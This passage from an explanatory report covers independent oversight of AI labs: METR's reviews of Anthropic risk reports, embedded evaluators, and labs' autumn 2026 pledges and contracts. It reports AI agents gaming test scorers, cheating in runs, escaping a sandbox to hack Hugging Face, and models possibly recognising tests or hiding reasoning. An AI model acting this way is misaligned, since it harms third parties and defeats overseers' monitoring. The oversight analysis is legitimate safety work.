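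METR sorted its objections by severity. A "critical" objection would probably have changed the report's main conclusion, and a "significant" one would have cast real doubt on a supporting claim. An earlier version of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor objections. The version METR published on 28 October had 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised the report.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its remaining significant objections were that:

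- Opus 4 might pursue harmful aims without writing out any reasoning about them
- the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests of its behaviour as tests
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

METR discounted these worries partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That reason would weaken with every better model.

### Agreement on weaker grounds

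METR began the next review, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026, six days after the model's release. It asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. It also sets out two major disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning.

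One concern was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests of its behaviour as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

The other concerned the evidence that Opus 4.6's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three called this likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, leaving no one who thought the model could do this. METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them, but could not tell how much.

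After Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the dropped objections was that Anthropic had looked for the origin of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses rewards, although other parts could produce them too. The objections about artificial tests and the survey remained. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which changes resolved its objections.

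METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That evidence now looks somewhat weaker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a hacking test in January 2026. Anthropic found the case that August through transcripts that its own search for break-ins had missed, which it noticed while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The incident happened before the release, so it does not contradict METR's point about public use, but the seven-month delay in finding it suggests that a lack of known incidents partly reflects how hard people have looked.

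In May 2026, METR reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's broader February risk report. In that chapter, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had again used a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's deeper objection was that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating it, and that this could also be dangerous.

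METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR anticipated that Anthropic would correct the survey count but still found the support inadequate.

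METR agreed with Anthropic in October, March and May, but its agreement meant less each time. By May, METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the work behind it.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed two of the report's chapters, with very different levels of access for each.

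In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to the company's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the internal version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would conclude.

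The review published on 5 November was part of a much larger project on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

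The dispute was about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's work. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

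METR found this difference in wording because it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. Testing a model could not have revealed it. Anthropic deserves some credit for leaving the comparison in, since it had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

Anthropic was much less open about the rest of the project. METR submitted about 100 pages of findings, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The rest appeared as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It attributed most of the speedup to AI.

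Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible. In the pilot review, however, METR had judged a few small redactions and found them reasonable. By November, METR had far more access, but readers saw a smaller share of what it learned and had to take most of the case on trust.

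Within days of the findings, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and still maintained that the model had not triggered its threshold for automated research. thezvi argues that nobody could be confident of this after reading METR's report. Anthropic could respond that AI alone might account for less than a doubling, because METR attributed most but not all of the speedup to AI. But METR also found that interviews and surveys at the company were consistent with AI causing a full doubling. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety framework.

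### What the safety framework promises

Anthropic had no firm obligation to seek these reviews. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides for a risk report every three to six months. The company says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review of those reports, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by thezvi, who sees no real commitment anywhere in the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review, but had not done so by the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

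Anthropic has done more than it promised, but the reviews do not yet cover everything. METR's two reviews of the August report did not cover the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio, a natural reviewer for that subject, has a review under way with Anthropic but does not appear to have published an opinion yet.

OpenAI has tried a narrower kind of review, in which METR advised it on the experiments it used to assess the risks of gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2025 METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response. Reviewing the method is especially important for such models because a company cannot recall weights once people have copied them. But this covers only part of what a review of a full risk report would, since a company can still make a bad decision based on sound experiments.

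### The Frontier Risk Report

An outside review of a company's risk assessment starts from the risks and evidence the company chose. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR instead chose the question and asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the material to answer it. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

The companies gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with descriptions of how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

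METR assessed whether the companies' agents could start running without permission (a "rogue deployment") by asking whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

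The companies could not veto the report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. However, until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without announcement. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

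| METR's work | Power to stop publication | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot review, October 2025 | Anthropic's approval under a non-disclosure agreement, informally understood as a check for secrets | No changes by Anthropic |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | General veto for Anthropic | METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | None, but each company could leave silently | Redactions, mostly without a notice |
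| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Veto for Anthropic | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | No veto mentioned; Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted; METR could disclose this |

These terms did not improve steadily. METR wrote in March that it wanted to move away from general vetoes, yet Anthropic still had a general veto over the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators. They also had less information than METR had for the pilot review a year earlier. The premise of Retention has to account for this step back, which a count of reviews alone would not show.

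### How working relationships shaped the report

METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. This need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

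Leaving out a weak, irrelevant claim is good practice. It is more worrying that METR alone decided which claims and redactions were relevant, while hoping to be invited back. A reader commenting under METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Mother Jones reports that critics raised the same concern about METR's November work at Anthropic.

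METR stands by its conclusions, and their content somewhat supports its position. An evaluator trying to please four companies would be unlikely to report that their agents could plausibly go rogue on a small scale. The pressure to please them probably had more effect on details about individual companies, especially comparisons that might have shown customers and lawmakers which company had the weakest safeguards. Because companies could leave silently, readers also cannot know whether another company joined and left after seeing its private report.

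Firmer rules would leave less room for such pressure, but reviewers would need specific claims or measurements to apply them to. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which a METR staff member wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. The field also has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Reviewers must therefore rely heavily on judgement, which is hard to check when they cannot publish the evidence. METR wants clearer standards in future assessments for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

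## Evaluators inside the company: the idea and the first pilots

METR wrote most of its reviews from documents and answers that companies had sent it. If a company left something out, METR might not have known to ask for it. Embedded evaluators depend less on what the company sends them.

### What an outsider gains by moving in

Suppose an evaluator wants to check how well Heron's developer monitors the AI agents working inside the company. The developer could build her a copy of the monitoring system to test remotely, but she could not easily tell whether it matched the original. The copy would also go out of date quickly. Charnock and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers constantly retrain their internal models and give them new tools and permissions.

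An evaluator inside the company can run a test through the live system and see whether it raises an alarm. She can ask the engineers where they think the system is weak and check their answers against the incident logs. If the two don't match, she can investigate that afternoon instead of negotiating for another batch of sensitive files.

A published figure can be accurate and still mislead readers who lack this context. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic went unmonitored, but it did not run its monitors of models' reasoning on the hacking tests that led to its worst known incident, described below.

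Being there has a drawback too. Staff may censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of models |
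| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work; the developer explains any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, as long as the work takes, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Throughout, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
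| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, the fact of the visit, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly, with narrow redactions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person, a senior employee, the board, a government | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

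Alignment is on the list partly because training can hide a problem. A model may openly reason about deceiving people halfway through training and later stop writing this down, so the finished model looks harmless. Evaluators who receive only the final checkpoint can't see that history. The developer's own tests may also miss the problem. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a version of Opus that sought reward by cheating, although it readily joined a simulated hacking attack.

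The argument for a continuous presence is that the alternatives have weaknesses. A fixed visit ends on the agreed date even if the evaluators have just found something. If the developer decides when to invite them, it can wait until it expects good news, and a regular schedule gives it time to tidy up before each visit. But evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may start to see things the company's way. Rotating them would help, but it would remove people who had learned how the systems work. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues based elsewhere could review the findings instead.

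They would let a company redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluators would control the rest of the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and its reasons for rejecting the others. Announcing only that a visit took place could do harm, because people might assume all was well.

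The route to the board exists because a safety chief may lack the power or incentive to act on a finding that is expensive to address. It works only if the board is independent enough to overrule management. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for the most serious unresolved cases, but they concede that this could discourage companies from taking part while participation is voluntary.

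### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Other industries already have resident inspectors. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion.

AI companies could borrow several of the working arrangements that let bank inspectors see a bank's secrets without the bank losing control of them. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. Some senior American examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised.

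The comparison with bank and nuclear inspectors fails because METR lacked their legal power. Banks and nuclear operators must admit inspectors by law, and the inspectors' agencies can order changes. METR entered Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. Either company could have refused it entry, or carried on working if METR had left in protest. Bank examiners also have detailed rules to apply, whereas AI evaluators still lack an agreed way to measure some of the risks they look for.

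International nuclear inspections are a closer match in some respects. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends, partly to protect industrial secrets, and the state may have its own people accompany the inspectors. Inspectors can go only to agreed points within declared facilities, but they can make unannounced visits, which no AI developer is known to have accepted.

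### Three weeks at Anthropic

In the March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, one METR researcher spent three weeks on part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses the researcher found.

Three weeks were therefore enough to find real flaws, but the pilot could not show that the rest of the system was sound. It was also a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR's public report describes no formal route for escalating a complaint if Anthropic had declined to fix something. METR and Redwood Research later used the same format at OpenAI, where they also spent three weeks testing the monitors.

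### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with reduced safeguards and supposedly without internet access. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

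Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation that traced the break-in to OpenAI's models the next day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI.

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for the analysis. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

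METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July.

The team could not examine the agents' use of improvised message boards during training, which began in May, or their takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned fixes. METR had proposed that investigators ask how training produced the behaviour and whether it belonged to a wider pattern, but the agreement excluded both questions.

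Some of the excluded matters were at least as important as the attack. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents using a message board and getting online in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Outsiders had no mandate to ask why the warning had not reached those leaders, so the public has only OpenAI's account.

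#### What the team could see

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The team began with about 80 transcripts, records of an agent's actions and reasoning. It then received about 200 more, and the full record of the message board only late on the last day. The team told OpenAI that it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited it back on 5 August.

During that second visit the team found that it had only a minority of the evidence. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the team had transcripts of roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The team then traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a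 likely author. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

The team could read the agents' raw chain of thought and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. It also had to ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure instead of retrieving it directly. Charnock and colleagues count the visit as an embedded assessment, but it gave less access to live systems than the March pilot.

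#### AI agents as research assistants

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, more than the team could check properly.

The errors were serious. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were studying. One described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The team could not rule out deliberate deception by its assistants, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

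These problems affect the report's finding about the agents' motives. OpenAI had first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but the investigators concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The detailed figures on motives came from an AI classification of 100 agents, which the team had no time to check carefully.

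According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a real-world test of using AI against rogue AI, and thinks it fell short. The investigators' view was more mixed. They believed that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the job would have been impossible in six days without AI. The experience therefore supports longer visits and larger teams at least as much as it counts against using AI.

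#### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quotes more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, which paraphrases others. The team said that, apart from these quotations and the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

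A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the method would fail catastrophically in a truly dangerous case. Another replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first access was not enough. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the team had no right to the extra visits, and a company with more to hide could have ended access after two days.

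### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Although the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later promised evaluators employee-like access, companies considering it have three main worries.

One risk of having evaluators inside the company is that they could learn trade secrets. An evaluator in the office can overhear a conversation about an unreleased model, or learn from engineers how they solve a problem that competitors are stuck on. Charnock and colleagues propose company laptops, activity logs, separate rooms, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. With strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor at once.

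Both sides can cite METR's security record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves stole METR's key to public models and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) has since tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials and added spending alerts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. An organisation that handles several companies' secrets will attract attackers. But the thieves stole a key for remote access, and working on site reduces the need to send such keys outside the company.

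Tight control of information also makes it harder for investigators to check their work. After leaving OpenAI's offices, the investigators could no longer check some of the episodes they were describing, as they note in several footnotes of their report.

The legal worry is harder to answer. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A court could also order the release of evaluators' notes, which would not exist if the company had never invited evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, a chance for the company to correct factual errors, and a duty on evaluators to warn it of any legal demand for their records. They accept that much of the risk would remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would provide no assurance. They also mention an exit clause that would let a company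 block publication of the findings. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would suppress the reports the public most needs.

The objection that evaluators take up staff time is the easiest to answer. They need vetting, equipment and answers to their questions, but so does any new employee. An incident can disrupt a company far more. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach had temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research. The burden is probably heavier for the evaluators than for the company, because few organisations can do this work and any researcher they send to a company's office is unavailable to test models before release.

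## The promises of autumn 2026 and the contracts that followed

METR made short visits to Anthropic and OpenAI in spring and summer 2026 at the companies' invitation. In September, the chief executives of both companies promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Both companies had signed contracts by mid-November, but the contracts differ greatly in how closely they match the promises.

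A *pledge* is a public statement of what someone intends to do. It binds only to the extent that someone else can enforce it, and its terms must be precise enough for a breach to be clear. Suppose the head of Heron's developer pledges to give evaluators employee-like access, and an evaluator later asks for the logs of an internal test. If the company refuses, she can complain publicly, but that may not embarrass it into changing its mind. She could insist on seeing the logs if a contract listed them, and a law could let a regulator insist even after the contract had expired.

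### Two pledges in one day

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

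He proposed three steps. Companies would embed outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. In his view, embedded evaluators make the other steps verifiable, and a promise to slow down means little unless someone outside the company can check it.

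Under the pledge, evaluators from an organisation such as METR would get "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage in which he calls the evaluators "permanent". Nolan (2026) also used that word in the headline *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

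Sam Altman replied the same day on X. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too. Later that month, OpenAI added that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. That condition fits poorly with employee-like access, because an employee who notices something odd can often investigate without negotiating first.

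Anthropic also had more in place than OpenAI when the promises were made. On 12 August, METR had begun studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so Amodei was promising to extend something that already existed in part. OpenAI had hosted only two short investigations.

### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

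The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The external auditor or evaluator would assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The companies said that, whether or not a law required these steps, "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

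Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. The companies are to meet and write standards themselves.

The accord covers more companies than the two pledges did, but its wording on outsiders is much weaker. A company could hire a consultancy for a week to test its monitoring, show the results only to its board, and plausibly claim to have complied. The accord doesn't require companies to give outsiders employee-like access, a lasting presence or the right to publish. OpenAI could therefore honour the accord and still break Altman's pledge. The board committee is still a useful addition, because it gives evaluators someone above management to report to.

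### The fight over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for considerable control, according to two people familiar with the talks. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

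The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the proposed protections included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew of earlier dealings, described a problem these measures don't solve, which is that the information a company most wants to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. In its 2025 pilot review, for example, METR needed an estimate of the computing power behind Claude Opus 4 to explain a risk, and that estimate was among the information Anthropic most wanted to protect.

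Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies describe the companies' positions when they were asked, so the sources may still have been right about early October.

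Evaluators were publicly pressing for better terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on minimum conditions had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR probably had unusual bargaining power with Anthropic, because Amodei had named it in his essay and Anthropic would have struggled to explain METR's absence.

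### Anthropic's contract with METR

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team must not share what it learns with other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects.

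Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Not every evaluator has these publication rights. In the three-tier system described at the start, METR is the only evaluator on the top tier, while SecureBio, on the lowest, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic gives newer partners less access and freedom at first, while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

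The tiers make the premise of Dependence a company rule, at least for evaluators. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before becoming an embedded evaluator. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, had no comparable public record with the company. Anthropic named Faculty as an embedded evaluator four weeks before METR, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Yet in mid-October Anthropic still described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, so the planned investment apparently did not make up for the lack of a history of working together.

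### OpenAI's four contracts

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed.

The table compares these contracts with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on accounts by Reuters, Clubic and thezvi, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and announcements by two assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash means that none of these sources gives the term.

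| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
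| Team and length | Six people; pledged as ongoing | Six people; four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Systems and documents | About as much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
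| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask for others | – | Researchers approved by OpenAI | – |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in fixed categories | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | Editorial control, with redactions; no results on internal-only models | Lessons published along the way; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

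OpenAI's contracts are narrower in nearly every respect. But its general list of resources includes source code, while Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, so METR's access at Anthropic may not be greater in every detail. The comparison also depends on which contracts are chosen. Transluce controls the text of its report on OpenAI, apart from the redactions and the ban on results from internal-only models, whereas SecureBio needs permission to publish about Anthropic.

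Two of OpenAI's publication rules could keep important findings from the public. The first concerns what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. But OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. If it refused to confirm the remark or share the logs, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of gossip, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But OpenAI controls many of the possible second sources, which makes the rule harder to defend.

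The other rule prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. As METR argued in 2025, models can do harm inside a company before the public hears of them. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions to the same committee.

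METR's contract with OpenAI also covers less than METR wanted. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

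A second METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly than METR's exercise that summer did. It would be directly relevant to the accord, whose signatories promised an independent check on whether their monitoring works. In November, however, OpenAI described the assessment as only preliminarily agreed, because the two sides had not settled its scope.

### Three dismissals

That autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi does not judge whether the firings were justified.

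All three publicly criticised OpenAI's new contracts, arguing that the structure made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to hide and that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

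The three may hold a grudge against OpenAI, but the published terms support much of their criticism of the contracts. The dismissals are harder to judge. Without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing people for being candid with evaluators.

Either way, the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to talk, as thezvi warns. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This also makes it hard for employees to raise concerns discreetly through the evaluators.

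### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

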